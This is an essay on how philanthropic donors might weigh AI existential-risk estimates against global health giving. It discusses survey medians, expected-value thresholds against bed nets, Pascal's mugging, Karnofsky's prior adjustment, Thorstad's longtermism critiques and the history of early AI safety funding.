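Later surveys have asked different people about different outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The Harvard audience answered a nearly identical question before the event began, and their median was around 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about this danger, and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from new evidence.

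*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents pointed out that the question combined very different outcomes, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

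The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" meant that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" meant that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The two estimates are more useful to a donor than a single average because a donor can learn a lot about which kind of progress is happening well before 2100.

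| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

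Individual researchers attach conditions to their estimates too, which people drop when they repeat the number. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two such researchers in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His estimate might be much lower without those assumptions.

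O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that surveys shouldn't ask for such probabilities, because the answers hide how uncertain researchers are and how much their concerns differ. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

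These answers show that extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers, but they don't show that most think it very unlikely. Someone who puts extinction at 5% could easily worry more about fraud and fake news, which are certain. Funders also don't need to prioritize what researchers worry about most, since the most common worries may already attract plenty of money.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

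Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, argued in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Hickman asked which range they meant and how big the increase would be. Words like "negligible" don't answer these questions, because people understand them very differently.

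Hickman also argued that numbers help people find out why they disagree. Suppose Ann puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million and Bob puts it at 10%, and then someone uses AI to help shut down the American power grid for a day. Ann, who had thought such an attack only 1% likely, raises her estimate to one in a thousand. Bob, who had expected an attack like this, raises his only to 10.2%.

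Ann's numbers are inconsistent, though. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and would then put extinction at one in a thousand, that possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to her estimate, which is ten times the total she started with. This mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have noticed it if Ann had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "unlikely" after it.

Hickman's example of a successful forecast is less convincing. Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The site's combined forecast rose from 34% that month to 70% on February 11, while some news outlets were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. But countries have invaded one another many times, and this question had an answer within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for such events. Hickman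 shows that stating a number can improve an argument, which is a good reason for a donor to write one down, but doesn't show that the number is close to the truth.

### Belief and Plausibility

Two experts who both give a probability of 25% may mean quite different things. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to distinguish these meanings. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

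One of the die's six sides is known to have a star, two are known to have none, and three are hidden. Lohn calls the 1/6 known to have a star the *Belief* that a roll will show one. Four sides could have a star, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. If someone turned the die over and showed the hidden sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

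Until then, anyone who has to give a probability must assume something about the hidden sides. Lohn suggests 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. This treats the hidden sides as similar to the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would answer 5/12, or about 42%. Both answers are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from either one how much of the die the person has seen.

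Lohn therefore describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. If the expert then states a probability, Lohn calculates it as

p = C/(C + N)

The table shows three views that an expert might express as "25%".

| C | N | I | Plausibility | What the expert means |
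|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | The odds are well known, as when drawing a heart from a full pack of cards |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | There is hardly any evidence either way |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | There is some evidence for catastrophe and none against it |

By Lohn's formula, only the first two rows give a probability of 25%. In the third row, the expert says "probability" but means Belief.

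A donor should treat these views differently. New research would hardly change an estimate like the one in the first row. But in the second row, a finding that raised C from 0.001 to 0.002 would raise the probability from 25% to 40%, so a study might be well worth funding. Lohn suggests that people who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. A grantmaker could easily ask an adviser these questions.

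Some disagreements about the probability might come from different views of the evidence against catastrophe. In a follow-up to the tournament, a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both could have a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics had strong evidence against catastrophe (N = 0.4995) and the worried group had almost none (N = 0.0015). Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks, based on the groups' arguments, that their Beliefs did differ.

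The method has its own problems, most of which Lohn admits. Experts have no practice at estimating their own ignorance, and the several rules for combining their answers can give very different results. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2% for both, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

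A donor who hears that the Belief is 0.1% and the Plausibility 99.7% still doesn't know whether to fund a grant. The donor needs either a probability or a rule for choosing without one. Calculating expected value requires a probability, so it helps to know how precise that probability has to be.

### How exact the estimate has to be

Suppose a donor has $100 million and can save a life for $5,000 through a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation. That would save 20,000 lives. If the donor counts only the 8 billion people now alive, an AI grant does as much good when it reduces the chance of extinction by

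20,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000025

or 2.5 in a million. The reduction is the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the grant removes. If the grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, the risk has to be above 2.5% for the grant to beat bed nets. If it removes one thousandth, the risk only has to be above 0.25%.

The table turns this into a cost per life saved, using three of the medians above.

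| Fraction of the risk that $100 million removes | Risk needed to match bed nets | Cost per life if the risk is 0.38% (superforecasters) | If it is 3% (AI experts) | If it is 25% (AI safety leaders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% | $3,300 | $420 | $50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | $33,000 | $4,200 | $500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% | $330,000 | $42,000 | $5,000 |

The last column makes the grants look better than they should, because the AI safety leaders' 25% estimate includes futures in which people lose power but survive.

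If a donor expects the grant to remove one thousandth of the risk, the grant is better than bed nets on both the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates, so the donor doesn't need to decide which group is right. If the donor expects it to remove only one hundred-thousandth, bed nets are better on both estimates. The disagreement matters between those two fractions. At one ten-thousandth, for example, the grant is slightly better on the AI experts' estimate and clearly worse on the superforecasters'. A donor who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right would use the average of their estimates, 1.69%, and choose bed nets.

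A low enough probability can still rule a grant out. If the risk is below 2.5 in a million, even a grant that removed all of it would do less good than the nets. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is well below that, and so are some of the tournament's answers. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. A donor therefore needs some reason to reject the lowest estimates, but doesn't need to choose between 1% and 5% before considering any grant.

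These calculations are rough in other ways. Counting years of life would raise the threshold somewhat, because a child saved from malaria may live another 60 years, which is more than the average person alive today has left. But counting future generations would lower it enormously.

The fraction of the risk that a grant would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. If all donors kept spending $1.8 billion a year, the estimated total for 2026, they would spend $18 billion in ten years. Suppose this removed a tenth of the risk. Each $100 million would then remove about 1 part in 1,800 of the risk on average, and the risk would have to exceed 0.45% for the money to do more good than it would if spent on bed nets. If the $18 billion removed only a hundredth of the risk, that threshold would be 4.5%. The superforecasters' estimate is just below the lower threshold, while the AI experts'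 estimate is well above it but below the higher one.

No survey of extinction risk helps a donor decide whether the risk is closer to 10% or 1%. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the author concedes that the estimates have "gigantic error bars". The author also expects some people's work to do net harm, although nobody agrees about whose. If a grant has a 60% chance of removing one thousandth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding as much, on average it removes only one five-thousandth. The risk would then have to be 1.25%, rather than 0.25%, for the grant to do more good than bed nets.

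A donor also needs to know what safety work a risk estimate already assumes. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the probability of an asteroid strike has a natural baseline, the chance of a strike if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems reliable so they can sell them. A forecaster who says 3% may be assuming that donors will keep funding safety research. If so, the risk without that research would be higher than 3%, and a donor who used that figure to decide whether to stop funding it would undervalue the research.

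Nor is it safe to estimate the risk and the fraction separately and multiply the averages. Research may achieve least where the danger is greatest, because a system that nobody can control is also one that a modest research budget won't fix. For example, suppose there is an even chance that AI is fairly easy to control or very hard to control:

| | Risk of extinction | Fraction that the grant removes | Reduction in risk |
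|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly easy to control | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| AI is very hard to control | 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| True average | 10.05% | About 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 in a million |

The grant's real expected effect is 1.5 in a million, below the 2.5 in a million that would match bed nets. But a donor who multiplied the average risk by the average fraction would get about 51 in a million and think the grant was 20 times as good as the nets. Grantmakers should therefore ask applicants both how severe they think the danger is and what their project would achieve if it turned out to be severe.

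People's funding preferences don't simply follow their probability estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among several existential risks, and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share despite their low estimate. The AI safety leaders, whose median estimate was 25%, leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% of them put technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources. They gave higher priority to advocacy and policy work, and broadly agreed that the field needed talented people more than money.

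## Whether extreme stakes can make up for a vague probability

A donor may not know whether a grant would remove a thousandth of the risk or a millionth. One argument for funding it anyway is that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny, poorly understood chance of preventing it is worth paying for. Philosophers who study decisions are wary of this argument because the same arithmetic can justify giving money to almost anyone.

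### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. He named it after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer. In Yudkowsky's version, the stakes are finite. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. This number is too large to imagine. Even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

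The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who multiplies lives by probabilities should pay unless the chance that he is telling the truth is small enough to offset the enormous number of lives he threatens, and no ordinary reason for doubt makes anything that improbable. Yudkowsky was thinking of a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A very short program can specify a gigantic number, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. He thought paying would be absurd but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

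*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, and promises to return the next day with many times that amount. Pascal has a good answer at first, which is that larger repayments are less likely. There may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but the chance of 20,000 is much lower. If probabilities fall at least as fast as promises grow, a bigger promise is no more tempting than a small one.

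The mugger then claims to have magic powers, which would make a large promise as easy to keep as a small one. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain in happy days is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99

and Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger could have asked for his house just as easily by adding a few zeros. A donor who reasons like this will end up funding whoever makes the most extravagant claim, and evidence will hardly matter.

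### Whether an AI grant is like paying the mugger

Supporters of AI safety funding reply that the risk is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. Median estimates in recent surveys run from a fraction of a percent to 25%, and even a 0.38% chance of a crash would be reason enough for an airline to ground a plane.

Unlike the airline, though, a donor can't remove the whole risk. Suppose donors spend $18 billion on AI safety over ten years and this removes a tenth of a 3% risk of extinction. A $1,000 contribution then lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 6 billion, which looks much more like the mugger's probability.

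Voting is a better comparison. One person's vote may have only a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election, but voters together certainly decide it. In the AI example, 18 million donors who gave $1,000 each would lower the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. But if 18 million people each handed a wallet to Bostrom's mugger, the chance that any of them would get the promised reward would be at most about one in 550 million. The case for a small donation therefore depends on whether the whole effort has a decent chance of working, which doesn't follow from the fact that AI might well be dangerous. If $18 billion would remove only a billionth of the risk, pooling the money wouldn't help.

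A mugger's argument can also work without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute influence that everyday actions might have on it. If 10¹⁶ people are yet to live, for example, and the pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing extinction, buying it saves ten lives on average. A grant needs some evidence that it would lower the risk at all, which the pint lacks.

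### Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky proposed a way to resist the argument that charities working against extinction must be the best ones to support because "any imaginable probability of success" is enough. He had met people who argued this, and he thought they were treating a very rough estimate as a measurement.

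One of his examples was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. It gave each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5, and averaged them with the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scored about 3.97, and one with a hundred scored about 4.88. A few enthusiastic reviews might be luck, so this method kept a beer's score near the average until more came in.

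Dario Amodei worked out the equivalent for charities. A donor starts with a prior, which is a view of how much good such projects usually do. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Somebody then estimates that a particular project does an amount of good *x*, and the error in that estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation *e*. The donor should expect the project to achieve

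(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Take a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 100 so rough that its standard deviation is also 100. The result is

(1 + 0.01) / (1 + 0.0001) ≈ 1.01

A donor who is told that a project is a hundred times as good as usual should conclude that it is about 1% better than usual. If the standard deviation of the estimate were only 1, the donor should conclude that the project is 50.5 times as good as usual.

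Karnofsky also used the formula against a common defence of long shots, that a project would be worth funding even if its estimate were 99.99% likely to be worthless. With an estimate of one million, the expected value after that discount is still 100. But if the error is as large as the estimate, the formula gives 1.000001. Because bigger claims come with bigger errors, they count for less, and the formula gives no reason to pay Pascal's mugger.

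The result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a project worth 100 is 99 standard deviations above the average. A donor with this prior has in effect decided that no such project exists, and no realistic evidence could change that. The rare large successes that justify hits-based giving, which Karnofsky later adopted, would never occur under this prior. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that health programmes don't follow a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

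In a fat-tailed prior, very good projects are rare but not impossibly rare. The table compares the bell curve with a fat-tailed prior that also has a mean of 1, where projects at least ten times as good are a hundred times as rare. Errors in the fat-tailed columns are multiples, so a typical error of ten means that an estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

| Claimed value | Bell-curve prior, error as large as the claim | Fat-tailed prior, typically wrong by a factor of ten | Fat-tailed prior, typically wrong by a factor of three |
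|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 | 9 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000001 | 370 | 160,000 |

A bell-curve prior is reasonable for a charity that does much the same thing as hundreds of others, such as delivering a familiar vaccine in one more district. But AI safety grants mostly fund research or training for researchers, and a few discoveries account for much of the value of research, so a fat-tailed prior seems more appropriate for them. Even with that prior, a donor can't take estimates at face value. If an estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, a grant estimated to be a hundred times as good as usual should be expected to be less than twice as good. A fat-tailed prior also exposes the donor to Pascal's mugging again, because it doesn't fully discount the largest claims.

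Nobody can look up the right prior. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all charitable spending, and noted that nobody had any of these figures. He preferred to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it. His most useful advice for AI donors was to look for several unrelated lines of evidence, since their errors partly cancel. Combining two independent estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of ten, reduces the error to about a factor of five. If both estimates were 100, the adjusted value would rise from 1.7 to about 3.6.

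### Choosing without a single probability

The adjustment still assumes that a donor can state a prior. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not determine a single probability. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used two urns to show how people react to this kind of uncertainty. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the colour matches.

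Most people prefer the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because they would have to think the unknown urn is less than half red and also less than half black, which is impossible. They seem to dislike not knowing the odds. The urns are equally good by ordinary expected value, because nothing suggests that the unknown one favours either colour.

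Bed nets are like the known urn, and AI grants are like the unknown one. Suppose a donor with $100 million consults three advisers about AI. One thinks AI can't cause extinction. The other two put the risk of extinction at 3% and 25%, and both expect the grant to remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, counting only people alive today.

| Use of the $100 million | If there is no risk | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 25% |
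|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| AI safety grant | 0 | 24,000 | 200,000 |
| Half on each | 10,000 | 22,000 | 110,000 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is the least bad. Applied to lives saved, it favours bed nets, which save 20,000 lives whoever is right. But a donor could instead apply it to the deaths that remain. The worst case is then a 25% risk, or 2 billion expected deaths, and the AI grant reduces that number the most. Cautious donors can therefore use maximin to defend opposite choices, depending on which of these outcomes they measure.

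Satisficing means setting a minimum standard and choosing an option that meets it under as many accounts as possible. If the donor wants to save at least 10,000 lives under all three accounts, bed nets and the split both pass and the AI grant fails. If the donor wants to save at least 22,000 under two of the three, the split and the AI grant pass and bed nets fail. The split meets both standards, so the rule gives a donor some reason to diversify. But the outcome depends largely on the standard, and the rule doesn't determine where to set it.

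To use expected value, the donor has to give each account a probability. With equal probabilities, the AI grant saves about 75,000 lives on average, far more than the nets. The grant still comes out ahead if the donor gives the 25% risk any probability above 10% and assigns the rest to there being no risk.

Expected value seems the best of these rules for a philanthropist, provided the estimates are already adjusted for their errors. People may reasonably dislike unknown odds when they bet their own savings, but whether the donor knew the odds makes no difference to someone whose life a grant saves. The dislike does have one practical use because, as Karnofsky pointed out, if donors rewarded the highest estimates however uncertain they were, charities would have strong reason to make large claims and disclose little.

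In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2021) considers a more permissive approach, the maximality rule, which allows any option unless another does better on every probability that the evidence permits. If the evidence rules out none of the three accounts, the rule allows all three rows of the table. This reflects how little the donor knows, but it doesn't help the donor choose among the rows.

### When a grant might raise the risk

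Some AI grants may raise the risk, as Karnofsky warned in 2016, and larger stakes are then no longer a clear reason to fund them. The three advisers' accounts leave out this possibility, since the worst outcome they consider is that a grant has no effect.

Every action has unforeseeable consequences. A donor who delays a colleague by a minute may change whom that person meets, and so who is alive in 200 years. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that such cases needn't trouble anyone, because there is no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one. Cases are difficult when people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Research that makes AI systems more reliable could reduce misalignment, but it could also make the systems easier to sell, which would attract investment and bring more dangerous systems sooner. There is no reason to think that these two effects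 exactly cancel.

Suppose a grant changes the chance of extinction by three in a million, and p is the probability that it lowers the risk. With N lives at stake, it saves on average

(2p − 1) × 0.000003 × N

| Probability that the grant lowers the risk | Lives saved if 8 billion are at stake | Lives saved if 10¹⁶ are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −4,800 | −6 billion |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4,800 | 6 billion |

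A donor who knows only that p is between 40% and 60% can't tell whether the grant does good or harm. Counting future generations makes the answer more than a million times as important, but no easier to find. The donor would do better to try to estimate p more precisely, for instance by asking a critic of the project how it could backfire.

Bed nets have this problem too, to some extent. Children who survive malaria grow up, work and have families, which affects the economy and the environment for centuries. If the far future matters enormously, these side effects may matter more than the lives saved, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. Mogensen concludes that, when the long term counts, no compelling theory both takes the depth of this uncertainty seriously and supports effective altruists' usual ranking of causes. This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks causes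 by their effects on the distant future, but much less so for a donor who counts only the effects that people can reasonably foresee.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a milder view. Its author is often deeply uncertain about what to do, but considers this ordinary difficulty and doubts that it stops other people from reasonably reaching a conclusion. That seems right about many grants. For example, there are few obvious ways that helping hospitals fix software flaws could make extinction more likely. It is much easier to see how research on training methods could do so, and a donor needs a specific reason to think that the benefits of that research are larger than the harms.

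### Thorstad's objections to counting future generations

Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, often defend work to prevent extinction by counting everyone who might live later. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such calculations leave out too much.

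Bostrom's figure assumes that if people avoid one catastrophe, they survive for the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, they would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk at 15% to 20% for this century alone. A donor may be able to reduce the risk over the next few decades, but can do very little about the risk a million years from now.

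Thorstad works out the consequences in another paper, *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he credits to Ord. The model assumes that each century people survive has the same value and that the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is 20%, surviving this century brings five centuries of human life on average, including this one. Halving this century's risk adds a 10% chance of getting them, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2%, surviving this century brings 50 centuries on average, but halving the risk adds only a 1% chance of getting them, which is again worth half a century. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f centuries of life, however high the risk is.

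Pointing to many terrible dangers can weaken the case for large spending, because if humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, saving it once doesn't add much time. Saving it is more valuable if later centuries are better than this one, but this adds much more value when the risk of extinction is low.

Thorstad uses a published biosecurity estimate to show how much such omissions can matter. In its most optimistic version, spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Adding a 20% risk per century from all causes raises the cost to $50. Counting only the reduction in this century's risk raises it to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

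His last objection is that longtermists often estimate future population from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, but people may choose to have far fewer children than it would take to reach those numbers. The global fertility rate has fallen from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. If it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe, according to a projection that Thorstad cites. Settling other planets might also help less than it seems. In a model by Christian Tarsney, settlers spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing extinction risk beats global health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad calculates that the risk would have to be below about 0.15% per century if each new planet instead took 1,000 years to fill up before anyone moved on.

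### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad accepts that the enormous values would return under one assumption, which is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". New technology makes the danger high until people learn to control it, and the risk then falls to almost nothing. Surviving this century could then secure a very long future. Thorstad (2022) suggests that the arguments for this assumption that don't appeal to AI are too weak. One argument that does appeal to AI is that very advanced systems might protect people from every other danger.

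In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that a large enough future can make up for low probabilities. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before people reach it. Together these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100, which makes little difference if the future might hold 10⁵² people, as one estimate has it. The blogger treats slow population growth the same way, since even a 1% chance that people fill the available space divides the value by only another 100.

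This reply is fair, since a 10% chance is not the tiny probability of a Pascal's mugging, and Thorstad's models don't show that lasting safety is less likely than that. But as one reader commented, the case now needs AI to be powerful enough to remove all other risks, as well as dangerous enough to kill everyone. A donor who finds the catastrophe too speculative has no reason to be more convinced that AI would remove the other risks.

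Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that 10⁵² is a gross underestimate, because there is some chance, perhaps one in a trillion, of vastly more happy minds, and some chance of infinitely many. This is Pascal's mugging again, because the conclusion depends entirely on the largest number anyone can imagine. Another reader pointed out that if one action has infinite expected value, every action does, since an infinite future remains possible whatever anyone chooses. A donor could then no longer say that AI research is better than bed nets or any other use of the money.

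### Which arguments need future generations

Jones's estimate of what society should spend and the comparisons with bed nets in earlier sections count only people now alive, so Thorstad's objections don't affect them. The table shows what a donor gains by also counting future people. It assumes a $100 million grant and a 3% chance that AI causes extinction this century. It also assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and, in the last two rows, that the population stays at 8 billion.

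| What extinction would destroy | Cost per year of life if the grant removes 1 in 10,000 of the AI risk | If it removes 1 in 100,000 | If it removes 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining years of people now alive | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Those years and 30 billion future lives of 80 years each | $12 | $120 | $1,200 |
| A future with a 20% risk of extinction in every century | $8 | $83 | $830 |
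| A future in which the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one | 4 cents | 42 cents | $4 |

The first row gives the earlier comparison in years of life. Bed nets cost about $100 per year of life, so the grant has to remove at least one ten-thousandth of the AI risk to match them. The grant is about ten times as good in the middle rows, which use Thorstad's own assumptions. This is consistent with his conclusion that reducing extinction risk may be valuable, but not astronomically so.

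The argument that even a tiny effect on the risk is enough relies on the bottom row, though a donor doesn't have to be sure that row is right. If there is a 10% chance that it is right and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20%, a grant that removes one millionth of the AI risk costs about $40 per year of life, which is still less than bed nets cost. But an effect that small is also the hardest to distinguish from no effect or a harmful one. If the grant were slightly more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, it would do the most damage in the long and safe future described in the bottom row.

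## What early funding achieved and whether waiting was the better choice

Some of the early grants for AI safety are now about ten years old, so a donor can compare what the funders hoped for with what happened. Donors could instead have invested the money and spent it once the danger was clearer. Karnofsky gave a reason to wait in 2011, when he argued that later researchers with better tools would quickly redo any work donors had funded in advance.

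### When work on a distant risk is worth most

In 2014 Toby Ord compared the reasons for acting early with the reasons for acting late in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk was more pressing, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

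Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Changing direction is easier before a field has trained hundreds of specialists in the wrong subject. Skills and well-run organisations last for years, so building them sooner gives people more use out of them. Recruits can bring in more recruits, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Money invested at 3% a year doubles in about 24 years. A community that grew by 20% a year for that long would be about 80 times as large, although real movements slow down once they have reached the people who are easiest to interest.

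Ord was less sure about another reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Some research may have to happen in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If so, a donor who starts late can't fully make up for the delay by hiring more people.

Without using a model, he guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that could show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable among academics. One reader of the essay thought the exception should be larger, because a movement that only talks about doing research will "attract people who like to talk about research".

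Ord's advice assumed that most of the danger would come 25 to 35 years after his essay, because surveys of AI experts suggested an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Coefficient Giving now thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If it arrives in 2030, only 16 years after the essay, people should have moved from recruiting to technical research much sooner than Ord suggested.

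### Professors, students and the 2015 research programme

Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute tested whether established researchers would work on AI safety if paid. Applicants asked for nearly ten times the $10 million available. This showed that donors could find people to fund, which had been uncertain. It is weaker evidence that the applicants were worried about AI, because academics are good at presenting work they already want to do as what a funder is looking for.

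Without the gift, most of these researchers would presumably have kept their jobs and studied something else. Other donors were unlikely to replace Musk. Dewey said in 2017 that few other funders had entered the field over the previous year, despite growing attention to AI. The money therefore probably changed what some people worked on for up to three years. Its lasting value depends on how many of them stayed with the subject afterwards.

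Open Philanthropy tried to build something more permanent, a research field. According to Dewey, a field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on the problem, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, so Open Philanthropy paid for all of them. One of its largest grants went to Stuart Russell and several other professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and another to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal.

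Russell would probably have argued for AI safety without the grant, since he had already said publicly that giving machines the right values was a problem. The grant more likely affected how many students worked on it. An American doctorate in computer science often takes five or six years, so a student who began in 2017 would have finished around the time ChatGPT made AI safety a mainstream concern. If donors had waited until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the first students they paid for would finish in about 2028. This is a strong argument against having waited, because more money later could not have shortened the training by much.

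Bengio's later work is harder to credit to the Montreal grant. He now chairs the International AI Safety Report, but rapid progress in language models has changed many researchers' minds, including some who never received a safety grant.

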